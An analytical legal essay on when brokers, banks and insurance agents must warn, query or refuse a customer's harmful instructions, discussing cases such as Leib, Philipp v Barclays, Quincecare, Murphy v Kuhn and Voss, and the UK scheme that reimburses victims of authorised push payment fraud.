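### Customers who won

American courts most often cite *Leib v. Merrill Lynch* (1978) for the broker's limited role. In that case, a federal court in Michigan held that a broker need not warn a customer who controlled his own account that his heavy trading was unlikely to be profitable. *Economic Suicide* (Black and Gross, 2003), a study by two law professors who ran a securities arbitration clinic, points out that *Leib* is less harsh than its reputation. The court also said that every broker must inform the customer of the risks of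 buying or selling a particular security, though how much the broker must say depends on the customer's intelligence and experience.

*Leib* therefore gives some help to a customer who wants to bet the household savings on options. The broker would have to explain that options can become worthless, but would not have to give an opinion on the bet. *Robinson v. Merrill Lynch*, a 1971 decision that both judges in the Kwiatkowski case discussed, stated more bluntly that the broker's job is "to execute the order, not to discuss its wisdom".

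Under *Leib*, a broker can also control an account without formal authority. Courts look at the customer's age, education and experience, at whether the customer and broker are friends, and at whether the broker often traded without asking. Frequent conversations about investments tend to show that the customer was in charge, so Sabini's 20 or 30 calls a day helped Bear Stearns.

In *Gochnauer v. A.G. Edwards & Co.* (1987), the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama went further. Black and Gross describe a married couple with conservative recorded aims and an account mostly in municipal bonds. The couple asked their broker whether any other investment would pay more. He suggested options trading and sent them to a self-styled expert outside the firm, whose background he had not checked. The expert guaranteed them a 15% return.

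The trial court found that the couple had not relied on the broker's recommendation of this expert. It still held the broker liable for advising and helping them to open a speculative options account, and the appeals court agreed. A broker who sees conservative customers turn to speculation because of an unusual guarantee should warn them of the risks. The savings order is a similar shift. But the couple's broker had first suggested options, so the case is weaker support for a customer who calls with a plan already made.

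In *Beckstrom v. Parnell* (1998), an elderly Louisiana man, once a knowledgeable investor, had suffered a stroke and told his broker that he now looked to the broker for guidance. He decided on his own to switch between mutual funds, researched the alternatives and gave the orders, which incurred heavy charges. The court held that the broker should have warned him explicitly in writing about those charges. The judges found the case difficult and ruled for the broker before changing their minds at a rehearing. The result fits the Second Circuit's exception for customers with impaired faculties.

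*Quick & Reilly v. Walker* (1991) fits less well. Walker was an experienced options trader who had chosen a discount broker because it made no recommendations. She sued after the October 1987 stock market crash, and a jury found the firm negligent, apparently for not warning her how much she could lose, but also found her 45% responsible. The firm had earlier limited her trading and then lifted the limit, and according to Marrero an executive had told her during the crash that her account was "in good shape". The case is weak authority because the court did not publish its decision as a precedent and the firm had not appealed the finding of negligence.

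Regulators have also protected novices. Jacobs cites a 1983 decision in which the federal commodities regulator considered a beginner who wanted to trade futures on bags of silver coins, a market so thin that on some days nobody traded. The regulator held that the standard risk statement was not enough and that the broker should have explained this particular danger. English law has much the same rule for solicitors, who must point out a risk the client may not have seen.

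California's courts have described brokers' duties in the broadest language. In *Twomey v. Mitchum, Jones & Templeton* (1968), a state appeal court said that "good ethics should not be ignored by the law" and that a broker must find out about the customer's finances and warn the customer who wants to follow an unsuitable strategy. But the broker had recommended the unsuitable investments, so the court did not have to decide what a broker owes a customer who chooses alone. Even under *Twomey*, a broker who has given the warning may carry out the order.

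### The debate over "economic suicide"

Black and Gross use the phrase "economic suicide" for trading that is ruinously risky for a customer who does not understand the danger. They conclude that, under the law at the time, a broker could knowingly allow such trading. The customer could recover only by showing that the broker had made an unsuitable recommendation, controlled the account or misstated an important fact.

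The usual justification is that adults should take responsibility for their own investments. Letting customers recover losses from their brokers would also give them a kind of free insurance and a reason to take bigger risks. Black and Gross observe, however, that discount brokers' advertising drew many inexperienced people into the markets in the 1990s. The corporate scandals that followed also shook confidence in the idea that disclosure protects investors.

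Most disputes between US brokers and their customers go to arbitration, where panels seldom give reasons and do not bind later panels. Newspapers had reported that arbitrators were compensating customers for economic suicide regardless of court rulings. Black and Gross examined more than 100 awards to check this. Most customers who relied on an economic suicide claim alone received nothing. Nearly all the customers who won could also show something else, such as a recommendation or a breach of the special rules for options. The sample was limited because many awards included no explanation and some were not public.

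Two of the best-known awards went to Joel Peterzell, an active options trader who lost heavily in the 1987 crash and brought claims against two firms. One panel awarded him almost $150,000 because the firm's own policies required it to act when a customer was clearly heading for ruin. The other awarded $39,500, saying that a firm must keep checking whether options trading still suits the customer. Both panels in effect imposed a duty to monitor, which no court had placed on a broker that did not control the account.

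Black and Gross found only one award that clearly rested on a duty to save the customer from ruin. A divorced woman with little experience had invested her settlement, meant for her children's education, on tips from an internet chat room. She lost more than $150,000. The brokers who took her telephone orders had heard her crying and knew many of the trades made no sense. The panel awarded her $70,000.

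Another customer said she had mistakenly ordered 200 options contracts instead of two in each of six orders, and lost $113,434. The arbitrators thought the branch manager should have checked with her personally, but they rejected her claim, noting that she had waited a month to object. She might have done better to argue, under the agency rules on interpreting instructions, that the firm should have asked what she meant because the orders were so unusual for her.

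A broker who refuses an order also takes a risk. Black and Gross cite a California case in which a court upheld a jury's verdict against a firm that had refused a trade it considered unsuitable, although some arbitration panels have supported firms that refused. A standard study guide for the brokers' licensing exam advised brokers to explain why the trade might be inappropriate. If the customer insisted, they were to get a written acknowledgement of the warning, mark the order as unsolicited and place it.

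Black and Gross would turn part of that practice into law. They favour a duty to warn customers about risky strategies as well as individual securities, but oppose any duty to monitor the account or to stop the customer. They reject some lawyers' comparison of brokers to bartenders, whom many states hold liable for serving drunk customers, because the harm from a bad trade is much harder to foresee than the harm from another drink.

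This seems the right place to draw the line. Monitoring would turn a cheap order-taking service into an expensive advisory one, and stopping the trade would take the decision away from the customer. A warning takes only one conversation. It won't help someone like Kwiatkowski, but it could greatly help a person who has never bought an option. The conversation has to be a real one, though. Black and Gross suspect that the form letters many firms send to customers who trade too much mainly benefit the firms, which can use them later as a defence.

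### Rules that apply only to recommendations

Regulation gives American investors more protection than the common law does, but most of that protection applies only when a broker makes a recommendation. The two main regulators are the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's own body. FINRA's suitability rule, Rule 2111, requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer's finances, goals and tolerance for risk.

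Since June 2020, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest has set a higher standard than the suitability rule for recommendations to retail customers. The suitability rule still covers other recommendations, such as those to institutions. Under the regulation, a broker must act in the customer's best interest when making a recommendation and may not put its own interests first. It must also disclose the important facts about its services and conflicts, and weigh the risks, rewards and costs of what it recommends.

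Suggesting the savings trade would almost certainly have broken this standard. When the customer orders the trade unprompted, neither rule requires the broker to ask whether it is suitable. Regulation Best Interest applies when the broker makes the recommendation. Like the Second Circuit's rule, it creates no duty to monitor the investment afterwards unless the broker has agreed to do so.

Much therefore depends on what counts as a recommendation. Black and Gross describe guidance from 2001 by FINRA's predecessor, which looked at whether a communication amounted to a "call to action" and how closely the firm had tailored it to the customer. A firm makes a recommendation if it analyses a customer's online activity and then sends specific investment suggestions, whatever it calls them, but not if it only lets customers search its website for data on a wide range of shares. The same distinction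 matters for trading apps and automated brokerage orders.

### Safeguards for customers who choose alone

Some protections apply even when the broker recommends nothing, and the most relevant to the savings order is the approval of options accounts. Under FINRA's Rule 2360, a firm must gather information about a customer's finances, aims and experience before it lets the customer trade options. A qualified supervisor then approves or rejects the account, and the customer receives a standard booklet on the risks. This resembles the checks UK firms make for some execution-only services. But the firm approves an account for a type of trading and does not review each trade. A customer approved two years ago to buy options with spare cash may face no further check before spending the household's savings on them.

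Futures customers must receive a risk statement like the one Kwiatkowski signed. Black and Gross report that in 2003 the futures industry's regulatory body went further and required a broker to tell a customer if it believed futures were too risky for them, even if it had recommended nothing. The customer could still go ahead, and the broker could open the account. The broker therefore had a duty to warn and was then free to obey, but this duty applied when the account was opened, not to each trade.

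Margin rules limit how much customers can borrow. Investors must usually put up at least half the price of shares they buy with a broker's loan, and must then keep their own stake at 25% or more of the shares' value. Brokers must also explain the risks of borrowing. Courts have consistently held that margin requirements exist mainly to protect the firm, so a customer generally cannot sue a broker for failing to enforce them. Margin requirements can also hurt the customer, as when margin calls forced Kwiatkowski to sell into a falling market. They do not protect the customer with the savings order, because customers must pay for short-dated options in full.

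Stricter margin rules have long applied to day traders, who buy and sell the same security within a day. FINRA's rules classed a customer as a "pattern day trader" after four or more such trades in five business days, unless these were a very small part of the customer's trading. The customer then had to keep at least $25,000 in the account. In September 2025 FINRA's board approved a plan to replace this system, including the $25,000 minimum, with margin requirements based on the customer's risk during the day. The change required the SEC's approval. Both approaches limit how much a customer can trade with borrowed money, and neither depends on whether the customer understands the trade or can afford to lose.

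## A bank and a deceived customer: Philipp v Barclays

Kwiatkowski understood the bet that cost him $215 million, but criminals had lied to Fiona Philipp about the purpose of the payments that cost her £700,000. She sued her bank for carrying out her instructions. The UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023) is now the leading English decision on whether a bank must protect customers from instructions they would not have given had they known the truth.

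### How the fraud worked

In February 2018 someone claiming to be from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, phoned Philipp's husband, Robin. The caller claimed to be investigating fraud inside HSBC and Tilney, an investment firm that held much of Robin's savings. Over several calls the couple came to believe they had to move their money to "safe accounts". The fraudsters made one call appear to come from the National Crime Agency, and another from the mobile phone of a real detective.

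That detective had visited the couple on 5 March and warned them that she believed someone was defrauding them. They refused to cooperate. The same day, Robin moved £950,000 from Tilney to his wife's current account at Barclays.

On 10 March the couple went to a branch and asked Barclays to send £400,000 to a company in the United Arab Emirates. Robin falsely told the cashier that he had dealt with the company before. Three days later they sent £300,000 to another company in the Emirates. Before each transfer Barclays telephoned Philipp, who confirmed that she wanted to go ahead.

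The detective returned on 15 March with a colleague, and the couple again turned them away. The next day the police contacted Barclays, and the bank froze the account. Philipp then tried to send the remaining £250,000. When Barclays refused, she and her husband falsely told its fraud department that they would lose a contract unless the money went that day. They accepted that they had been deceived only after a third police visit, on 26 March, by which time they had lost most of their life savings.

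Banks call this authorised push payment (APP) fraud, because the victim authorises the bank to "push" money to an account the criminal controls. If a thief takes money without the customer's authority, UK regulations require the bank to refund it, usually by the end of the next business day. Philipp had no right to a refund under those regulations, because she had authorised both payments herself.

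### Why the bank had to pay

Barclays asked the High Court to dismiss the claim without a trial, arguing that it had no duty to refuse her orders even if it had reason to suspect fraud. The High Court agreed. The Court of Appeal thought such a duty was possible and that a trial should decide. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with Barclays on this point, in a judgment by Lord Leggatt.

Leggatt began by explaining that a bank owes its customer the money in a current account as a debt, rather than holding it in trust. The bank reduces that debt by making the payments the customer orders. When it makes a payment, it acts as the customer's agent, so it has an agent's ordinary duty to obey, which is strict for a bank. If the account is in credit and the order is valid and clear, the bank must pay promptly and need not consider "the wisdom or risks" of the payment.

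Philipp relied on the bank's duty to use reasonable care. Leggatt held that this duty applies only where the order leaves the bank something to work out or choose. If the bank can choose how to send the money, it must choose carefully, and if the order is ambiguous, it should usually ask what the customer means. In a 1926 case, a customer telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque and gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number. The judges disagreed about whether the bank should have queried the order, but nobody doubted that the duty of care applied. Philipp's orders were complete and unambiguous, so the duty did not apply. Judge Jacobs had reasoned similarly about Bear Stearns, holding that a duty to perform accepted tasks carefully does not oblige a broker to take on new ones.

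Philipp's lawyers also argued that she had never intended to pay criminals. Leggatt answered that people who act on a false belief still intend what they do. The deception entitled her to claim the money back from the fraudsters, but it did not invalidate her order to the bank, which had not deceived her.

The court left the question of who should bear such losses to Parliament and regulators, who can gather evidence, weigh costs and set limits. Their ability to do this is a good reason for judges not to invent a compensation scheme, but a weaker reason to reject a modest duty to stop and ask questions, since English courts already impose one on banks in a closely related situation.

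### The Quincecare duty

The duty takes its name from *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*, a 1988 High Court case. Barclays had lent a company money to buy four chemist's shops. The company's chairman, Harry Stiller, ordered the bank to pay the money to a firm of solicitors, had them send it on to the United States, and stole it. Mr Justice Steyn held that a bank must not carry out an order if it has reasonable grounds to believe the order is an attempt to steal the company's funds. Barclays had no such grounds, so the company's argument failed.

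Steyn thought the bank had two conflicting duties, to pay promptly and to take care. He looked for a "sensible compromise" between letting banks work efficiently and protecting people from fraud. Leggatt accepted that, if this was the right method, the Court of Appeal could reasonably ask whether the compromise should also protect someone like Philipp. But he rejected the method, because he thought a judge should decide what a bank has agreed to do by looking at the contract, not by balancing competing public policies.

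He kept the duty but based it on the limits of the signatory's authority. A person who may sign a company's cheques has authority to spend its money on its behalf, but no reasonable company would authorise that person to steal it. A bank can usually rely on a signatory who appears to have authority. It loses that protection if it sees signs of dishonesty that would lead a reasonable banker to make inquiries and pays without making them.

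Leggatt illustrated the point with litigation from the 1920s. Sir Harold Reckitt went abroad and gave his solicitor, Lord Terrington, power to sign cheques on his account "without restriction". Terrington used one of these cheques to buy himself a Rolls-Royce. The House of Lords held that even those words did not authorise him to spend Reckitt's money on himself.

*Singularis v Daiwa*, a 2019 Supreme Court case, shows that this is very different from a duty to look after the customer's welfare. Singularis's only shareholder, Al Sanea, was also its chairman, president and treasurer, and only he could give orders about the money it held at Daiwa, a stockbroker and investment bank. He told Daiwa to pay about $204 million to other businesses he controlled. The trial judge found that any reasonable banker would have seen obvious signs of fraud, and held Daiwa liable for paying without proper enquiries.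 The Supreme Court upheld the decision, and Baroness Hale explained that the duty exists to protect a company from theft by a trusted agent.

Daiwa's customer was the company, which in law is a separate person from its owner, Al Sanea. If he had honestly invested the same $204 million on the company's behalf in a hopeless project, the company would have lost just as much, but the order would have been valid and Daiwa would have had to carry it out. A bank must ask questions when it has reason to doubt that an order is really the customer's, whether or not the payment is wise. That duty did not arise in Philipp's case because nobody doubted that her orders were her own.

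This basis also affects what the customer can recover. If a bank pays on a dishonest agent's order without making the enquiries it should have, it cannot deduct the payment from the account. The customer can claim the missing balance as a debt, without proving that enquiries would have exposed the fraud. Debt claims also have different rules on time limits and the customer's own carelessness, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *High Court Finds "Retrieval Duty" Arguable Against Sending Bank* (2025). In *Singularis*, which the parties had argued as a negligence case, the judge cut the award by a quarter because the company was partly at fault.

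The duty also protects individuals when someone else, such as a joint account holder, operates their account. Leggatt added that similar reasoning applies when a bank has reasonable grounds for believing that a customer lacks the mental capacity to manage money.

Peter Watts, who edits the leading English textbook on agency, has argued for a narrower rule, under which a bank could follow an authorised agent's orders unless the bank knows the agent is dishonest or deliberately ignores the fact. Leggatt saw no reason to exempt banks from the normal requirement to act reasonably when relying on an agent's apparent authority.

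A more practical objection is that a bank must stop and check if it suspects a finance director of stealing, but may carry on if it suspects that a stranger on the telephone is directing a frightened customer. The law of authority explains this difference but does little to help the customer.

### What the bank knew and Philipp did not

Leggatt left room for one exception. In an Australian case, *Ryan v Bank of New South Wales* (1978), the judge imagined a carrier told to leave goods on a factory's loading platform. If the platform is about to burn, the carrier should not follow the order literally. The judge thought that, likewise, a bank should not make a payment if a reasonable banker would know that the customer, knowing what the bank knows, would not want it made.

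The Supreme Court did not decide whether that test is correct. But Leggatt said that if the police gave a bank reliable information that an order resulted from fraud, and the customer did not know this, it might be right for the bank to tell the customer and check before paying. This closely resembles Mr Justice Laddie's rule that solicitors must report a risk they notice while doing their work if the client may be unaware of it.

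The exception did not help Philipp. She said the bank should have been suspicious because an unusually large sum had arrived in her account and was being sent to foreign companies she had never dealt with. But she knew all of those facts too, and Barclays had no material information that she lacked until the police contacted it on 16 March, after both payments had been made.

This account of what a bank knows seems too narrow. A fraud team also knows what such facts tend to mean together, and a customer who knows each fact may not recognise the pattern. The bank in the *Credit Lyonnais* case had its own copy of the lease, yet its solicitors still had to point out the danger in it. The best reply is that a client hires solicitors for their understanding of leases, whereas a current account customer asks the bank only to make payments. That reply is less convincing now that banks routinely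 screen payments for fraud.

Even a clear warning might have made no difference. Before the couple sent anything, a detective had told them they were being defrauded, and they lied to the bank to get the money out. Like the Second Circuit in Kwiatkowski's case, a court would have struggled to find that another warning would have changed the customer's mind. The bank saved the last £250,000 by refusing to send it.

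### Permission to refuse or delay

Barclays could refuse that payment because its standard terms allowed it to decline an order it reasonably thought was connected to fraud, including fraud on the customer. Philipp could not use this to show that Barclays had to refuse, because the UK Supreme Court treated a right to refuse as plainly different from a duty to do so. A bank that promised its customers it would block suspicious payments would be in breach if it failed to, but Barclays had made no such promise.

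If Barclays had had no term of this kind giving it a right to refuse, and Philipp's third payment had been genuine, she could have sued for any loss the refusal caused. In *Westpac New Zealand v MAP & Associates* (2011), a bank refused a payment because it believed that making it would assist a breach of trust. New Zealand's Supreme Court held that a reasonable belief was no defence. The bank had to show that paying would have made it liable, and it could not. English law is more generous to a bank that suspects money laundering, because paying without official consent could be a crime.

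Parliament has since given banks more time to investigate. UK rules normally require a bank to get a payment to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. Under the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, in force since 30 October 2024, the sending bank can hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. To do so, it must establish, by the end of the next business day after it receives the order, reasonable grounds to suspect that the order resulted from fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. It can hold the payment only for as long as it needs to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police, and decide what to do.

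The bank must normally tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the customer can do to help resolve it. It must also cover interest or charges the customer incurs because the payment was late. The regulations permit a delay without requiring one, so they reduce the risk to a bank that delays a payment but do not give a customer in Philipp's position a claim against a bank that pays at once.

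A short hold is well suited to this kind of fraud because criminals depend on urgency and on isolating the victim, and a few days give the police or a relative time to intervene. But persuading the Philipps took three police visits over three weeks, so four business days would not always be enough. A hold is also less useful against an ordinary bad decision. If a customer moves the household savings to a brokerage account to buy options, and nobody has lied to them, the bank has no fraud to investigate and must make the payment.

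### Trying to get the money back

The Supreme Court allowed Philipp's fallback claim to continue. She reported the fraud on 27 March 2018, but Barclays did not try to recall the money until about 31 May. Leggatt thought it arguable that the bank should have asked whether she wanted it to try sooner. It had no duty to do so before 27 March, because until then she stood by her orders. He also thought the chance of recovering anything from the UAE was slim.

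Lawyers call this possible obligation a "retrieval duty". Trying to recall the money after the customer reports a fraud does not conflict with the duty to obey, because by then the customer wants it back. In *Barclay-Ross v Starling Bank* (2025), a customer who had sent money to accounts in the United States and Belgium sued her bank over its attempts to recover it. The High Court struck out much of her claim but held that a retrieval duty was at least arguable. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court also held that she could claim only for the lost chance of recovery. For example, if prompt action would have given Philipp a 10% chance of recovering £700,000, her damages would be roughly £70,000.

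No court has resolved whether the duty exists. *Payment fraud*, a commentary by the law firm RPC, reports that claims against Starling and another payment firm, Revolut, ended through discontinuance and settlement.

The bank that receives the money appears to owe the victim no such duty, unless the victim is also its customer. In *Santander UK Plc v CCP Graduate School Limited* (2025), fraudsters had tricked a company into making 15 payments, totalling £415,909.67, from NatWest to an account at Santander, where they left only £5.39. In the High Court, Mrs Justice Eady rejected the company's claim against Santander. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *High Court on appeal rejects novel ‘retrieval duty’ on a recipient bank* explains that she held a bank owes strangers no duty to take steps to reverse payments its own customer has validly ordered. The company was too late to sue NatWest, according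 to CMS's *APP fraud*.

Gareth and Marilyn Hamblin, also victims of fraud, tried to use the Quincecare duty against Moorwand, the payment firm that received their money. Fraudsters had used a stolen identity to set up a company, RND, with an account at Moorwand. The Hamblins paid £160,000 into that account, and the fraudsters moved the money on. The Hamblins sued in RND's name, arguing that Moorwand should have realised that the person operating the account had no authority from the company.

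The argument ingeniously recasts the victims' loss as a theft from the fraudsters' own shell company. It succeeded in the High Court in 2025, but the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in July 2026 in *Moorwand Ltd v Gareth Anthony Hamblin & Ors* (2026). Solicitors Journal's *Moorwand v Hamblin* reports that the court restored the trial judge's finding that nothing had put Moorwand on inquiry. Victims who bring similar claims will therefore need strong evidence that the receiving firm had reason to be suspicious.

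### The reimbursement scheme

Regulators were already working on the question that Leggatt left to them while these cases were going through the courts. In 2016 a consumer group complained that banks had too little reason to prevent APP fraud. From 2019 some banks followed a voluntary code on refunding victims, and in 2023 those banks returned 68% of the money their customers lost, compared with 17% at most other firms. A 2023 Act required the payments regulator to create a mandatory scheme, which began on 7 October 2024.

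Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), a study by consultants for the regulator, sets out the main rules. The scheme protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities. It covers payments between UK accounts through Faster Payments, the system for most everyday transfers, or CHAPS, which handles large and urgent ones. It does not cover:

- international payments, including Philipp's
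- payments to cryptocurrency exchanges
- transfers between a customer's own accounts, unless someone else controlled the receiving account
- ordinary disputes with a seller over goods or services
- payments for an unlawful purpose.

A poor investment in a genuine company is not a scam, so the scheme would not compensate someone who lost the household savings on options.

The sending bank must usually refund the victim within five business days. It can deduct an excess of up to £100, and it need not refund more than £85,000 per claim. The receiving bank pays half of the refund. Previously, receiving banks had paid victims almost nothing, so they had little financial reason to close accounts that criminals were using.

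Customers must report the scam within 13 months. The standards of care also require them to pay attention to relevant warnings, report a suspected scam promptly, answer the bank's reasonable questions and agree to a report to the police. To refuse a refund because a customer fell short of one of these standards, the bank must show that the customer was grossly negligent, which means very careless. The bank cannot use this exception, or charge the excess, if the customer was vulnerable in a way that materially affected their ability to protect themselves.

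The regulator's guidance also limits which warnings count. A warning must be specific to the payment and make clear how likely the bank thinks the payment is to be a scam, so a general message shown before every transfer is not enough. A customer who ignores even a specific warning is not necessarily grossly negligent, because criminals often coach their victims to expect one. These rules give banks a reason to write warnings that might persuade customers, whereas the form letters brokers send to customers who trade too much rarely persuade them.

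Suppose a customer sends £20,000 by Faster Payments to someone posing as a police officer. In the table, the bank charges the full £100 excess whenever it can.

| Circumstances | Customer's refund | Sending bank's share | Receiving bank's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary victim | £19,900 | £9,950 | £9,950 |
| Vulnerability made the customer less able to spot the scam | £20,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
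| The bank proves gross negligence | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| The money went to an account abroad | £0 | £0 | £0 |

If a customer lost £120,000, the banks would have to refund no more than £85,000 between them, so the customer would lose at least £35,000 unless a bank chose to pay more. If Philipp's payments had gone to a UK account under today's rules, the £85,000 cap would have limited a single claim to about 12% of her loss. Barclays might also have argued that she was grossly negligent, because the guidance takes into account warnings from the police as well as from the bank.

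The scheme does not change what banks must do when they receive a payment order. A bank can still obey at once, but it now shares the loss if the payment turns out to be a scam. Customers cannot sue to enforce the scheme directly, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves disputes with financial firms for free.

### What the scheme has achieved

Most victims whose claims qualify get most of their money back. In the scheme's first 18 months, to the end of March 2026, banks refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). They closed 82% of claims within five business days and rejected only 3% on the grounds that the customer had not taken enough care.

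Victims as a whole recover a smaller share of their losses, because many payments fall outside the scheme. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) gives figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, which include international payments and larger companies. By that measure, victims got back 65% of their losses in the first half of 2026. Refunds also vary widely between firms, from 21% to 94% of losses according to Frontier Economics, although some of that gap reflects how firms record their data.

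It is harder to tell whether the scheme has reduced fraud. Frontier estimated that the monthly value of APP scams over Faster Payments was 21% lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023, a fall of about £73 million a year. Banks told the researchers that the scheme was an important reason for their stronger controls, and fraud fell most at the firms where it had been worst. That pattern suggests the scheme helped, but firms with unusually high fraud in one year would often improve anyway. The scheme also applied to every bank at once, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison.

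UK Finance objects that the study undercounts scams that victims discover late, such as romance and investment fraud. Frontier acknowledges this limit. It counted scams by the date they happened and collected its data in December 2025, before many victims would have come forward. UK Finance counts cases when banks close them, and on that basis APP losses rose 22% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. Some of those cases will be old, but the increase is a reason to doubt that the early fall has lasted.

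The estimated financial benefit is small once other effects are included:

- The £73 million reduction in fraud, less £44 million to £56 million in extra costs for banks, leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million a year.
- Adding £18 million for a likely fall in scams that victims have not yet reported, and subtracting £39 million for fraud that may have moved to international payments, leaves between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million.

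The £39 million figure rests on the assumption that the scheme caused most of the rise in international scams, which nobody has shown. On the other hand, Frontier thinks fraud would probably have grown without the scheme, partly because criminals now use AI to deceive people. The calculation also leaves out the distress that victims avoid. The scheme was probably worth having, but the evidence that it improved refunds is much stronger than the evidence that it reduced crime.

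There is no sign so far that guaranteed refunds have made customers careless, as banks had feared. The low rate of rejected claims proves little, since only gross negligence counts against a customer. But only 24% of consumers in one survey had heard of the scheme, and people are unlikely to take risks in reliance on a refund they do not know about. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 on possible changes, including clearer guidance on how much care customers must take. The regulator expects to announce decisions in May 2027.

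### The position in the United States

American law also depends on who authorised the payment, but it has no national equivalent of the UK scheme. The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's losses when someone else makes a transfer from the account without authority. The Act can protect a customer who is tricked into revealing a password that the thief then uses to make a transfer, but it generally does not protect a customer who is persuaded to send the money personally. State laws on wire transfers likewise let a bank charge the customer for a payment the customer authorised.

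Private rules provide some protection. Since 2023, Zelle, a payment network owned by large US banks, has required its members to refund victims of certain scams in which the criminal impersonates a bank, a business or a government body.

FINRA's Rule 2165 gives US stockbrokers a power similar to the UK power to delay payments. A broker may temporarily hold a payment or a trade if it reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting a customer who is 65 or older, or an adult whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. Like the UK regulations, the rule permits a hold but does not require one, and it does not apply to a customer who is simply making a bad investment.

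## Insurance agents and customers who ask for too little cover

A principal can also be hurt by asking for too little. Suppose a driver buys liability insurance with a limit of $500,000, pays the premiums for years, and then has an accident that costs $700,000. The insurance agent did exactly what the driver asked, but the driver complains that the agent, who sells insurance for a living, never mentioned that the limit was low.

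### The duty to obtain the cover requested

Under the usual American rule, an insurance agent must obtain the cover a customer asks for within a reasonable time, or tell the customer that it cannot. Otherwise the customer will assume that the policy is in place and stop looking for cover. But the agent has no continuing duty to advise the customer to buy more cover. Courts apply the rule both to brokers, who normally act for the customer, and to agents who sell for a particular insurer.

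Property Insurance Coverage Law's *2019 U.S. 50 State Insurance Agent Standard of Care Update* (2020) cites decisions to this effect from the highest courts of Michigan, New York and Wisconsin. It also quotes a textbook's explanation that becoming someone's agent does not in itself create a duty to give advice, which fits the general agency rules. New York courts still require customers who sue over missing cover to show that they specifically asked for it.

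### Murphy and the golf club's car policy

The leading case is *Murphy v. Kuhn* (1997), decided by New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals. Thomas Murphy was part-owner of a golf course. He had bought the business's insurance through Donald Kuhn's agency since 1973, and Kuhn had also handled his personal insurance since 1977. In 1990 an insurer threatened to cancel Murphy's personal car policy because of his children's driving records. Murphy moved his son's car, which was registered in Murphy's name, to the golf company's commercial policy. That policy paid up to $250,000 per person and $500,000 per accident, limits that had not changed since 1984.

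In 1991 the son was involved in an accident in Florida that killed one person and seriously injured several others. The settlements used up the $500,000, and Murphy said he had to pay another $194,429.50 himself, plus $7,500 in legal fees. He sued Kuhn for failing to advise him to buy more cover.

The court dismissed the claim without a trial. Murphy had never asked for a higher limit or discussed the limits with Kuhn. He had not met Kuhn about the golf company's insurance for about 12 years, because his business partner handled it. He said he had believed the limit was $1 million but could not explain why. Judge Bellacosa considered this an ordinary, though long, customer relationship.

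Bellacosa noted that courts elsewhere had found a special relationship, and with it a duty to advise, in three situations:

- The customer pays the agent for advice separately from the premiums.
- The customer and agent discuss a question about the cover, and the customer relies on the agent's expertise.
- They deal with each other over a long period in a way that would show a reasonable agent that the customer is seeking its advice and relying on it.

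The court did not decide when New York would recognise such a duty, because Murphy's evidence was insufficient in any case. The customer must prove that the agent took on the extra role.

The ruling is easy to defend on reliance, since Murphy showed no interest in the limits until they were exhausted. But Kuhn had arranged the personal policy that the insurer wanted to cancel, so he probably knew that a risky young driver was moving to the golf company's policy, which makes the ruling harder to defend. An English solicitor who noticed a comparable danger while doing a client's work would have to tell the client.

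### Voss and the leaking roof

Seventeen years later, in *Voss v. Netherlands Ins. Co* (2014), the same court, the New York Court of Appeals, let a customer's claim go ahead. Deborah Voss ran two modelling agencies. In 2004 she met Joe Convertino of CH Insurance, a brokerage, to discuss business interruption insurance, which replaces income while a business cannot operate. By her account, he asked for her sales figures to calculate the right amount of cover, then recommended a limit of $75,000 per incident. When she asked whether that was enough, he assured her that it was and promised that the firm would review the cover each year as her businesses grew.

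In 2006 Voss bought a building more than twice the size of her old premises, moved in, and added a café and a catering business. CH Insurance renewed the policy with the same $75,000 limit. The roof leaked in March 2007, and its replacement failed the next month, forcing all three businesses to close for a time. While she was dealing with the damage, she received a renewal proposal that cut the limit to $30,000. When she questioned the cut, another CH employee, Carrie Allen, replied that she "would take a look at it". The policy renewed at $30,000, and the roof failed again in February 2008.

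The trial judge dismissed the claim against CH Insurance, and an intermediate appeal court upheld the dismissal, partly because Voss had known the limits. The Court of Appeals reversed, four to three. Murphy had never raised the limits with his agent, whereas Voss said she had supplied figures, received a calculation, questioned it and accepted the broker's answer. If true, her account fitted the second of the three situations.

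The stage of the case also helped Voss, because CH Insurance could win without a trial only by showing that there was no real factual dispute about a special relationship. The judges also had to read the evidence in her favour. At trial, she still had to prove that the relationship existed and that she had relied on the firm's expertise in the relevant years. The Commercial Division Blog's *Court of Appeals Rules That Issues of Fact Preclude Dismissal* (2014) records that the majority called special relationships in insurance "the exception, not the norm".

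It is not obvious how special relationships will remain exceptional. In the New York Court of Appeals' *Oral Argument Transcript* (2014), Judge Graffeo, who later wrote the majority opinion, pointed out that anyone buying business interruption cover will have some discussion with the broker about the business. She asked whether that always creates a special relationship, and Voss's lawyer said it did not. Convertino's assurance about the amount of cover and his promise of yearly reviews probably set the case apart, but the court drew no precise line.

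Smith wrote the dissent in *Voss v. Netherlands Insurance*. He accepted that bad advice in 2004 might have made the firm liable, but nobody claimed that the 2004 advice was bad. By 2007 Voss knew her cover might be out of date, and she had asked for a new assessment but not received one. Smith thought that she could not have relied on advice she knew she had not been given, and that Convertino's unpaid promise to keep advising her was not binding.

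Smith's argument is strongest for the third leak, because Voss knew by then that the limit had fallen to $30,000. It is weaker for the earlier leaks. If a broker has promised to review a customer's cover every year, and renews her policy after hearing about her new building, she may reasonably think the broker has considered whether the old limit is still enough.

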